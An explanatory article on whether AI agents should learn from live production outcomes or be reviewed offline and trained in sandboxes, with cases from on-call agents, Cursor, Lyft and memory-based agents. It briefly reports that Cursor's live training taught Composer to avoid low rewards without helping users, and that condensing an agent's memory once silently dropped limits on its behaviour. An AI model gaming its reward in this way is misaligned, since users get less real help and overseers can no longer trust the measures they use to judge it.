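# Whether AI agents can learn from their own actions in production, and why high-stakes systems review them offline instead

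## What learning from production actions means

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It might restart a server, edit code or redirect network traffic. "Production" is the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers test on. An agent working in production can observe the results of its actions, and its developers can use a record of those results to change how it behaves next time. Developers disagree about how directly to do this, most of all in work such as keeping online services running, where one bad action can take a service down.

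Engineers call that job site reliability engineering (SRE). They take turns being on call, and when monitoring software detects trouble, it alerts the engineer on duty, who investigates. Some companies now send the alert to an agent first. Suppose an agent gets an alert because an online shop's checkout service is returning errors, and the service's memory use is at 95%. The agent restarts the service. Four minutes later the errors stop and the alert clears.

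The cleared alert alone doesn't show the agent whether a restart fixes checkout errors. It may, but a restart also empties a program's memory, which would only stop the errors temporarily if yesterday's release contains a memory leak. In that case the errors will return by morning, and the agent should have rolled the release back. The errors may also have come from a slow database that recovered by itself in those four minutes, or from a bad configuration change that an engineer on another team reversed just then. The alert would clear in every one of these cases.

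### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from the consequences of actions. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out its basic cycle: at each decision time $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$, the environment returns a reward $R_t$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$ follows. In the checkout incident the cycle runs like this:

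1. The situation is everything the agent can observe when the alert arrives: the error rate, the memory graph, the logs, the list of recent releases.
2. The action is the restart. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives each possible action a probability in that situation, say 70% for a restart, 20% for a rollback and 10% for waking a human.
3. The outcome signal is anything observable afterwards that bears on how well the action went. Here it is the alert clearing.
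4. The reward is a number that the developers' code computes from the outcome signal. Training tries to raise it.
5. The update changes the policy, so that actions which earned a high reward become more probable in similar situations.

A language model's policy is stored in its weights, the large set of numbers that determine what the model produces for a given input. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights. Developers ship this kind of update by replacing the checkpoint that serves users with a newer one.

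Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a worked example of a reward. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writing with two colleagues, supposes that the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developers can get this by giving 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

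$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which beats 0 exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Nobody has to program the threshold, because it follows from the three numbers.

The same arithmetic applies to the on-call agent. If a restart scores 0.75 when it clears the alert and −0.25 when it doesn't, and waking a human scores 0, training favours a restart whenever it has more than a 25% chance of clearing the alert. If the penalty is −3 instead, the restart needs more than an 80% chance. Whoever picks the numbers therefore decides how much risk the agent takes. A restart that only hides a memory leak until morning still scores 0.75, unless somebody writes code that checks again in the morning.

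For the update itself, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R(s,a)$ for the reward and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\cdot R(s,a)\right].$$

The first factor on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward pushes the weights towards actions that scored well and away from actions that scored badly. Averaging over many cases gives the direction that raises the average reward, and one incident contributes one noisy term to that average.

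### Adapting within an incident, and learning that lasts

Now suppose the restart fails and the alert is still firing ten minutes later. The agent reads the release log, finds that a new version went out the evening before, and rolls it back. It has used the outcome of one action to choose the next, but it retains nothing from this once the incident closes. If the same alert fired a week later, it would begin with the same restart. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes this kind of adaptation in Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts. The agent waits a set time after each fix and investigates again if the incident continues.

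Lasting learning changes how the agent handles the next incident. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write it as a rule $f$ that takes the current agent system $\Pi_j$, the record $\tau_j$ of what it did on task $j$ and the feedback $r_j$, and returns the system that will face the next task:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j).$$

Their definition requires the update to have a "persistent, policy-changing effect". They also sort methods by whether they act during a task or between tasks, but timing doesn't determine whether a change lasts. One method in their survey adjusts a model's weights for a single hard input and then resets them. Another changes the weights during a task and keeps the change. For the on-call agent, it matters whether the change outlives the incident, because the dispute is about lasting changes. Letting an agent try a rollback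 after a failed restart raises questions about permissions, but hardly anyone objects to it as a form of learning.

### What can change

By training, most people mean changing the model's weights. This has the broadest effect because the same weights produce every response the agent gives. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new tasks gets worse at old ones. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) calls this an open research problem. Live weight updates are still uncommon. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported in early 2026 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

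An agent can also learn with its weights fixed, by writing to a memory store that it reads later. Microsoft sells an on-call agent for its Azure cloud that does this. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent evaluates each conversation 30 minutes after it goes quiet and stores the symptoms, the steps that worked, the root cause and what didn't work, such as "Restarting didn't help". When trouble recurs on the same resource, the agent first consults its past sessions on that resource. If the checkout agent worked this way, its interpretation of the three o'clock restart would be among the first things it consulted the next time checkout failed.

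Instructions and tools can change too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an on-call agent that writes guidance files for itself. One file, described in AWS's *Learned Skills*, explains how to use the agent's diagnostic tools. It includes query templates that worked before and errors to avoid, and the agent regenerates it every 30 investigations. Operators can switch a file off, and the agent carries on without it.

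Researchers divide this list slightly differently. Chase separates the model, the surrounding code and the added context, while *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) distinguishes model, memory, tools and workflow. A more substantial disagreement is whether memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) limits the term "continual learning" to changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a network. Developers can go back to an older checkpoint, but they lose everything the model has learned since. The difference is real, but it concerns how easily people can undo a lesson. A wrong note about restarts can misdirect the agent at the next outage just as a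 wrong weight update can, so automatic memory belongs in the dispute over learning in production.

### Whose actions the data records

Training data is on-policy when the version of the policy now in training generated it, and off-policy when it comes from another version or from people. If an agent restarts a service during an outage, the record of that restart is on-policy data for the checkpoint that ordered it. Logs from an earlier checkpoint are off-policy, and so are records of how human engineers handled the same kind of outage.

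The distinction matters because the policy gradient formula averages over the actions that the current policy would take. Suppose restarts fix 60% of checkout incidents and rollbacks fix 90%. An old version that restarts in 90% of incidents and rolls back in 10% will succeed 63% of the time. A new version that splits its choices evenly would succeed 75% of the time, but the average from the old logs is lower because they consist mostly of restarts. Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting, here by counting each logged rollback five times and each restart about half a time. If the logs hold only a few rollbacks, though, one lucky rollback can distort the estimate. The correction is even harder with human records, since nobody knows how likely the engineer was to do something else.

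Each update therefore makes the existing data a little stale, and Jain explains that the only way to get fresh on-policy data is to deploy the new version and watch it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same constraint for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. They warn that off-policy training makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Developers who train models on live outcomes thus have a technical reason to ship often, apart from any wish to improve quickly.

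### How live is live

Learning in production is a matter of degree that depends on how often an agent's updates ship, who checks them, and what tests they must pass.

| Arrangement | What changes | How often | Check before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's on-call agent (Microsoft) | Memory | 30 minutes after each conversation | No human step; staff can read the lessons afterwards |
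| AWS's on-call agent (AWS) | Instruction files | Every 30 investigations | Automatic comparison with the live infrastructure, where the agent has access |
| Cursor's Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Weights | Up to every five hours | Automated test suites |
| Conventional model release (Jain; Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | Weights | Every few months | Evaluation of a frozen model |

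People may also review an agent's actions but not what it learns from them. Microsoft requires a user's explicit approval before its agent runs a command that changes anything in Azure, such as a restart, but the agent needs no approval to store the lessons it learns.

Even the conventional release is a kind of learning from production if developers collect feedback and retrain on it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) concede this in *Position*, where they argue that deployed agents should keep learning. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which performance decays until it falls below a level set by human experts, who retrain the system, and the decay starts again. They grant that this is also a learning rule, but one in which outside engineers trigger the update, whereas in the kind they favour the agent does. Gazi and colleagues treat the two kinds of learning as phases of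 one process, with learning during deployment, analysis between deployments under human oversight, and then redeployment. They note that the phases can overlap in time.

Live learning and offline review are best distinguished by whether people review the individual cases behind a change. In live learning, production outcomes automatically lead to lasting changes without that review. In offline review, the live agent stays fixed while people examine its record, and any change ships as a tested release. Composer's updates count as live learning because no one reviews the individual interactions behind them, even though every update passes tests.

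### What makes a system high-stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He uses two quantities, where $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome and $k$ is the number of decisions made before the data from one decision can inform training. The product $\rho k$ is the total damage a system can do before retraining can correct it, and the stakes are low when that is small compared with everything the system is there to protect.

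An unwanted code suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment, so $\rho$ is tiny and a poor model does little harm while its developers correct it. In on-call work, an agent can delete the customer database with a single decision. Frequent updates reduce $k$ but not $\rho$, so they would come too late to prevent that damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistake in production can disrupt a service immediately, and that the failure can spread further and faster than a human operator's because the agent works fast and at scale. Some errors are also hard to reverse. Even a rollback, which seems cautious, can remove security patches that other engineers have added since the faulty release.

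The stakes of an action also depend on when it is taken. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that taking one group of servers out of service might be low-risk on a quiet night but high-risk during a regional peak. A system is therefore high-stakes if a single action can plausibly do costly, fast-spreading or irreversible harm before anyone corrects the policy that chose it.

Developers and researchers take three positions on how an agent in such a system should learn. Behdin and colleagues want deployed agents to keep learning directly from live outcomes as long as there is a usable reward signal. Others would train the agent by trial and error in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and deploy only the trained result. The third position, close to Google's practice with its on-call agent, is to keep the live agent fixed, compare its responses with those of human responders after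 the incident, and release a change only after it passes its tests.

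## The case for learning from live outcomes

Developers often keep receiving information about how well an agent works long after they release it. For example, the makers of a coding assistant can count the suggestions that users accept, and a ride-hailing company knows which trips its drivers completed. Most developers still follow the train-then-fix practice, in which they freeze the agent at release. Behdin and colleagues argue that this wastes the information, and they define the situation in which it does.

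They call that situation "measurable deployment". The agent must be unable to reach the best possible policy, either because the environment is too complex for its weights to represent or because training would take more time, data or computing power than anyone has. A reward signal must also remain available after release. A checkers engine that plays perfectly doesn't meet the first condition. Researchers solved the game in 2007, so further learning can't improve the engine and its developers lose nothing by freezing it.

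Suppose that no policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation it will meet. Whichever policy the developers freeze, another would do better in some situations, and some of these will show up in the reward signal. Only an agent that learns from the signal can then move towards the better policy. The computer scientist David Abel and colleagues call a problem one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues adopt this definition and conclude that measurable deployment is always such a problem.

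### Why a frozen agent falls behind

Behdin and colleagues argue that even the best policy available at release would stop being the best, because the agent's environment keeps changing. They give four causes. The agent's own actions alter the environment, as when a recommendation system changes what its users want by repeatedly suggesting one kind of content. Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market, new regulations and ageing hardware. The system's operators revise their goals, so the old reward no longer describes what they want. And events occur that were absent from training, including rare and very damaging ones that the agent may treat as impossible.

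The checkout agent would meet all of these. If it restarts the service at every alert, the engineers may never notice the memory leak, and the alerts will come more often. Other teams ship new releases every day. Before a holiday sale, managers may decide that a minute of downtime matters more than the cost of spare servers. Sooner or later the payment provider will fail in a way that nobody has seen before.

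Behdin and colleagues illustrate the harm of freezing an agent's policy with a toy simulation, the Rusting Pendulum. An agent applies a turning force to a hinged rod, trying to swing it upright and hold it there, while rust makes the hinge stiffer. One agent updated its policy throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learning agent when the hinge stayed clean. When it rusted, they got worse because they had never learned the larger forces that a stiff joint needs, while the learning agent stayed close to its best. The trend held across 30 runs.

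The set-up favours the learner, because it receives an exact reward at every step and dropping the rod does no lasting damage. The researchers also note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. Still, the pendulum shows how a policy can fail after release even though nothing was wrong with its training.

### Whether freezing an agent makes it safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen agent's limits don't stay known after release. This challenges the usual defence of freezing, which is that developers can test an agent exhaustively, list the ways it fails and release it with known limits. They argue that as conditions drift, a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or requires people to step in, and both carry risks. They advise developers to monitor a learning agent's performance and safety limits continuously, and to keep a fallback policy to switch to if it misbehaves.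 They also suggest deliberately disturbing the agent during development, for instance by altering its rewards, to find out how well it adapts.

This is a good argument against freezing an agent and never updating it, but it is weaker against freezing an agent, reviewing its record and releasing updates, because that process also responds to drift, only later. The harm from the delay depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose an on-call agent resolves 80% of incidents by itself just after a release and loses one percentage point a week until the next release restores it. It will average six points below its best with a release every twelve weeks, and half a point below with a release every week. A faster review cycle would then recover nearly all of the loss, leaving little to gain from removing the reviewers. Live learning can help far more where conditions change within hours, as in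 city traffic.

Behdin and colleagues also argue that broad training gives an agent a better start but can't prepare it for everything, because a finite training run contains only some of the conditions it may meet. They add that even a job that seems never to change can do so, as when an industrial robot arm repeats one movement while its joints wear and its accuracy drifts.

They also concede that rewards can be scarce or unreliable in deployment. A robot vacuum cleaner gets constant feedback from instruments in its factory but only sporadic feedback in a home, and a failing sensor can give a learner false results. An agent can't learn without a reward, so they limit their position to deployments where developers can trust the signal. They criticize companies that already have reliable feedback, such as revenue or click-through rates, but still default to fixed policies. Their argument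 therefore applies to the on-call agent only if a cleared alert is a similarly reliable signal.

### Skills that nobody can rehearse

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by considering which tasks AI companies can train on. Companies train their models on huge numbers of tasks with checkable results, but Patel argues that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of the problem and reset them at will. Software tasks are grindable because, for example, a thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a program.

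An online order is just as easy to check, but nobody can send a thousand agents through Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel gives this as one reason models improved more slowly at operating websites than at coding. Developers can build clones of the websites, which Patel expects to become much easier as AI gets better at writing them.

Clones are of little use for learning to win a lawsuit, run an election campaign or build a company. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with small variations to find out which decision won it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also concludes that reliance on accurate simulators limits where reinforcement learning has succeeded. Patel sees no way to learn such skills except on the job.

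Deployment also shows developers things they can't guess, such as what happens inside the organisations that use a model, what they use it for and which mistakes it tends to make there. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and complains that almost none of that work improves the model.

An outage is harder to reproduce than a coding task but easier than an election. Engineers can break a copy of the checkout service and reset it as often as they like, but it's harder to copy the evening's traffic, or the colleague on another team who reversed a configuration change at the same moment.

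Patel also describes the opposing view, that training on enough resettable tasks might produce a general problem-solver that learns each new job while doing it. With a large enough context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), it could hold the six months of experience that a new employee needs. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he doubts it, partly because models can get worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. To him, this suggests that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones.

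His essay also describes a serious limit on the evidence for his own side. Weight updates need many examples, so the successful online-learning products have all had to learn the same thing from millions of users. He has seen none that learns different things for different users. Yet the knowledge he values most, such as how one company's systems fit together and what usually goes wrong there, is specific to one deployment and scarce. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that a start-up called Trajectory now sells a platform that retrains a client's model on the client's own feedback, but such retraining doesn't by itself reduce the number of examples a weight update needs.

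Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. By the end of a long session, a model has the whole session in its context and predicts better than it did at the start. Developers would train it to predict as well without that context. The method needs no outside reward, and it gives a training signal for every token (a word or fragment of a word), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one number for the whole session. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, users will give such an agent a thumbs up or down after a week's work. Today's evidence comes from simpler cases, in which one objective works for everyone.

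### Cursor's live training loop

Cursor has published two such cases, which concern its earlier Tab and Composer models. The company now belongs to SpaceX, which renamed the product Grok Build in November 2026, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. To avoid showing bad suggestions, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used a separate filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and withheld the suggestion if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model itself to make no suggestion when the user would probably reject it. According to Jain, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

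The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This means the number of useful suggestions hardly changed, while the number of unwanted ones fell. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor ran the comparison, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from live training and how much from other changes between the two models.

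Composer does longer tasks, editing files and running commands for a programmer. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues write that this has worked very well. They turned to live data because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Training on real users' reactions removes the error that comes from simulating them.

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and condenses them into rewards. The training code uses the rewards to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check the new version for significant regressions. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting responses to it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several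 times in a day.

The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, because after each release the log records the new version's own actions. Cursor also has to collect a lot of data because a single reaction is unreliable, since a programmer may delete a good edit after changing the plan. Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to see progress even when the data is fresh.

The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, then comparing the two groups.

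| Measure | Change with live training |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the time users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part, how long the test lasted or how large the margins of error were. Kept edits and dissatisfied messages also closely resemble the user responses that supply the reward, so the test is better evidence that training improved the measures it targeted than that programmers got more done. Live training also taught Composer some ways to avoid low rewards without helping users, which Cursor had to correct. Cursor credits the later Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods, so even here live training looks like a supplement to training in simulated environments.

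Another weakness of a single reward is that a rejection doesn't show what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer signal at Tencent Cloud, training a code-completion model on the code that users eventually wrote. For each request, the system records the text before and after the cursor and monitors the gap between them. When the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats whatever fills the gap as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, further automatic checks remove bad examples, and the completion model learns to produce the result from the original context.

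Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement extended to users outside the company and was still growing as the researchers added data. The method relies on the user's final code being correct, which Dong and colleagues defend by arguing that users are responsible for the result.

### Driver matching at Lyft

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, has used live learning since 2021 in the algorithm that matches drivers to riders, and it tested the change more openly than Cursor did. Every few seconds, Lyft considers the waiting riders and available drivers together and looks for the set of pairs with the highest total value. The nearest driver isn't always the best match, because when drivers are scarce, even the nearest may be far away, and a long drive to the pickup keeps that driver from other riders and worsens the shortage. The trip's destination also matters because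 the driver will look for the next fare there.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how the system learns what a match is worth. For each place and time, or state $s$, it keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of what an available driver there will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 that day and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. After each match, the system corrects its estimate:

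$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right).$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the place and time at which the trip ends, and $d$ is the trip's duration. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later earnings count for a little less, and $\alpha$ sets how much one trip changes the estimate. Suppose a $45 trip takes the Oakland driver to a part of San Francisco where the value is $210. Without the discount, the fare plus that value comes to $255, $30 more than the Oakland estimate of $225. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises by $3 to $228. When a driver sits idle, the estimate for that state falls. The next round of matching uses the corrected values.

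Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values offline from historical data and then kept them fixed for perhaps a week. Lyft's values change with the market. In Miami during the week of New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, they climbed above the previous week's level, then fell as the week ended. Behdin and colleagues argue for learning from live outcomes in environments like this, where conditions change by the hour and every match changes them a little more.

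Lyft couldn't evaluate the system with an A/B test. If half of the riders in a city had used the new algorithm, it would have spread drivers more evenly around the city for the other half as well, and the comparison would have shown too small a difference. Lyft therefore ran a switchback experiment, which turns the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time:

1. In each region, Lyft split the week into blocks of time and drew at random which algorithm would run in a given block. The next block got the other one.
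2. In the following week it reversed every assignment, so that each block of the week ran once under each algorithm.
3. It discarded the data around each switch, because drivers need time to move. Most measures took two to three hours to settle, which forced Lyft to use blocks of more than four hours.

Longer blocks mean fewer comparisons per week, so Lyft had to keep switching for a month across all its regions. Under the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

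The design handles interference between riders well, but it compares the new algorithm with Lyft's older, short-sighted one, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of learning live. A better control would have been a version that planned ahead in the same way but with its values frozen.

Lyft also limited the learner to setting the values, and a conventional optimisation procedure still chooses the pairs. The company decided against a deep neural network, which it considered too opaque for such a critical component. Instead, it built the values from simple factors such as area, time of day and type of vehicle, and staff can plot them on a map. Even so, an early version overlooked some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a noticeable number of cases. Co-author Sébastien Martin told Kellogg Insight (2023), a magazine of Northwestern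 University's business school, that with reinforcement learning "you give away a lot of control".

### Learning through memory

The coding assistants and Lyft's system all learn by changing numbers inside a model. An agent can instead keep its weights fixed and write what it learns to memory, as Microsoft's on-call agent does. This appeals to anyone who, like Patel, worries about how many examples training takes, because an agent can act on a note the first time it reads it, whereas one example barely changes the weights.

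In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent gains in this way on 97 customer-service tasks from a banking benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and looks up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Leading models succeed only about a quarter of the time.

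The researchers ran each of 97 tasks four times under each of three conditions, for 388 conversations per condition. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. The second agent learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. After every conversation, the second and third agents wrote a lesson as a rule for what to do in a given situation. When the second agent failed, it could record what to avoid but couldn't assert what would have been right. All 97 tasks ran once before any ran a second time, so an agent had to retain a lesson through many other conversations before it could use it on the same task.

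With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the results were as follows.

| Condition | Success rate | Multiple of baseline | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 1.0 | 13 of 97 |
| Memory, one-bit verdict | 10.3% | 1.6 | 16 of 97 |
| Memory, full correction | 17.0% | 2.6 | 32 of 97 |

The agents started at the same level, and those with memory pulled ahead over the four rounds. With full corrections, the agent solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the last. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline failed every time, while the agent with the one-bit verdict solved 5. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. The notes also helped other models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, which was better than with its own.

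The benchmark's verdicts and corrections were always right, which made the test easier than a real deployment, where feedback can be late, missing or wrong. The researchers ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company and tested their own product, though they have released their data and test code.

The agents also met the same tasks again, which matters because the lessons seem to have helped only when a similar situation came back. By the end of the opening round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents did no better than the baseline on tasks they were meeting for the first time. Tablan and colleagues argue that their agent didn't merely store the answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the notes helped a different model, but they didn't test new kinds of task. If the checkout agent learned the same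 way, it would respond faster to the second memory leak but have no head start on an unfamiliar failure.

Patel is sceptical of notes for a different reason. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write down what went wrong and pass the page to the next beginner, who has never played either. The banking results don't refute him, since those tasks depend on knowing the right rule, which can be written down. Diagnosing an outage takes some rule knowledge and some practised skill. Weights and notes may also work better together. Experiments in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its retained experience. Notes also carry risks. Tablan and colleagues cite research in which condensing an agent's memory silently dropped limits on its behaviour.

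The gap between 1.6 and 2.6 matters to this dispute because most of the improvement came from giving the agent the right answer after a failure, and outside a benchmark somebody has to supply that answer. In on-call work, that would usually be the engineer who fixed the outage.

### Many decisions, quick feedback, small mistakes

The successful cases come from similar conditions.

| System | Volume | Wait for feedback | Cost of one mistake |
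|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (Jain) | Over 400 million requests a day | Moments | A distracting suggestion |
| Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Billions of tokens per cycle | Under an hour | An edit the user has to undo |
| Lyft's matching (Azagirre and colleagues) | Hundreds of millions of matches a year | Seconds | A longer wait or a cancelled ride |
| Banking agents (Tablan and colleagues) | 388 conversations per condition | End of the conversation | None, as the customer is simulated |

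Weight updates need many outcomes because single outcomes are noisy. Suppose users accept 25% of one model's suggestions and 26% of another's. To detect that difference reliably, a developer needs about 30,000 suggestions from each model. Tab receives more than 4,600 requests a second, so even if only one request in ten led to a visible suggestion, it would collect all 60,000 in just over two minutes. A company with ten outages a day would need over sixteen years to detect a one-point difference between two on-call agents. It could detect a ten-point difference in about two months if its software and traffic stayed the same throughout.

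Much of this arithmetic doesn't apply to memory, so memory is the more likely form of live learning for on-call work. But an agent that learns this way can still make mistakes, and they do far more harm during an outage than in a code editor. Azagirre and colleagues, who want others to follow Lyft's example, acknowledge that online reinforcement learning has mostly been used in games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications.

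Coding agents may themselves be moving away from these conditions. Composer's users react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer because users would be judging finished work.

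## The case for practising in sandboxes

On-call work lacks the conditions under which live learning has succeeded. Outages are rare, and one wrong action can do serious damage. The agent can instead make its mistakes in a sandbox, where they do little harm. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report that these environments have become central to how the leading AI companies train their models. For an on-call agent, sandboxes have three advantages over production.

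Failures in a sandbox don't affect the production system. If the checkout agent deletes the customer database there, its developers can throw the copy away and start another. In Christiano's terms, the stakes are low because no single decision can do much harm.

Developers can also rerun the same situation thousands of times. In production, an agent that restarts the checkout service never finds out what a rollback would have done. In a sandbox, it can restart one copy and roll back another from the same starting point. A sandbox system running 2,500 attempts an hour could also detect a one-point difference between two agents in a day, while a company with only ten outages a day would need over sixteen years.

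Finally, the developers know the right answer because they planted the fault. In production, the cause is still uncertain after an alert clears. If they put a memory leak into the copy, they know that a restart only hides it, and they can score the restart accordingly.

### How a training cycle works

For the checkout agent, training would run like this:

1. Engineers build a copy of the shop, with its programs, a database of invented customers and a load generator that sends simulated orders.
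2. They inject a fault, such as a release with a memory leak, and wait for the alert to fire.
3. The agent receives the alert and acts. It might read the logs, restart the service and declare the incident over.
4. A program called a verifier, or checker, tests the state of the copy and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0.
5. The system destroys the copy and starts a fresh one, so that nothing the agent broke affects the next attempt.
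6. After several attempts at the same fault, the training code adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

Building the copy takes the most work. *From AI agent prototype to product* describes how the team behind AWS's on-call agent writes a few environments based on real applications and reuses each for many faults. In one scenario, a code change removes permission to write to storage from a service several steps down the chain from the one that raises the alarm. An environment can take 20 minutes to deploy, so the team keeps some running and injects new faults from time to time. AWS uses these copies to test its agent, not to train its weights, but training would need the same parts.

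Step 6 usually works by comparing attempts with each other. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained coding agents at the Chinese technology company Huawei with eight attempts at each task. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, the training code computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \delta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the eight rewards, $\operatorname{std}(r)$ is their standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This score takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

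Sandbox training therefore needs faults of the right difficulty. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate coding tasks and discarded broken ones and those that a comparable model solved in none or all of four tries, which left 2,699. When they trained on a random sample of unscreened tasks instead, the model's performance ended where it had started. The comparable model had never solved 73% of those tasks and had always solved 13%. A good set of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves. In one training run, the share of tasks on which all eight attempts had the same result rose from 45% in the first pass to 51% in the last. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

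Training on the screened tasks raised the model's score from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects that weren't in the training set. The model also became more careful, rereading a file after changing it in 98% of attempts by the end, up from 74%. The researchers ran each main experiment only once, so they don't know how much the gains would vary.

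### Practising with the product's own tools

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that assembles the model's instructions and runs its tools. Du and colleagues tested a rival coding model made by further training an existing one. It beat the existing model by 3.4 points in the harness for which its developers had reported results, but fell 0.4 points behind it in another. An on-call agent that practised with simplified tools might similarly lose some of its skill when it moved to the real ones.

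Cursor tries to avoid this by training in the harness that its customers use. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each practice attempt runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full set of development tools. Some tools, such as the one that searches code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company maintains a separate copy of them for training. A proxy controls all traffic to the internet. Cursor can also save a machine's files and memory mid-task, then copy the machine or resume the task after a crash.

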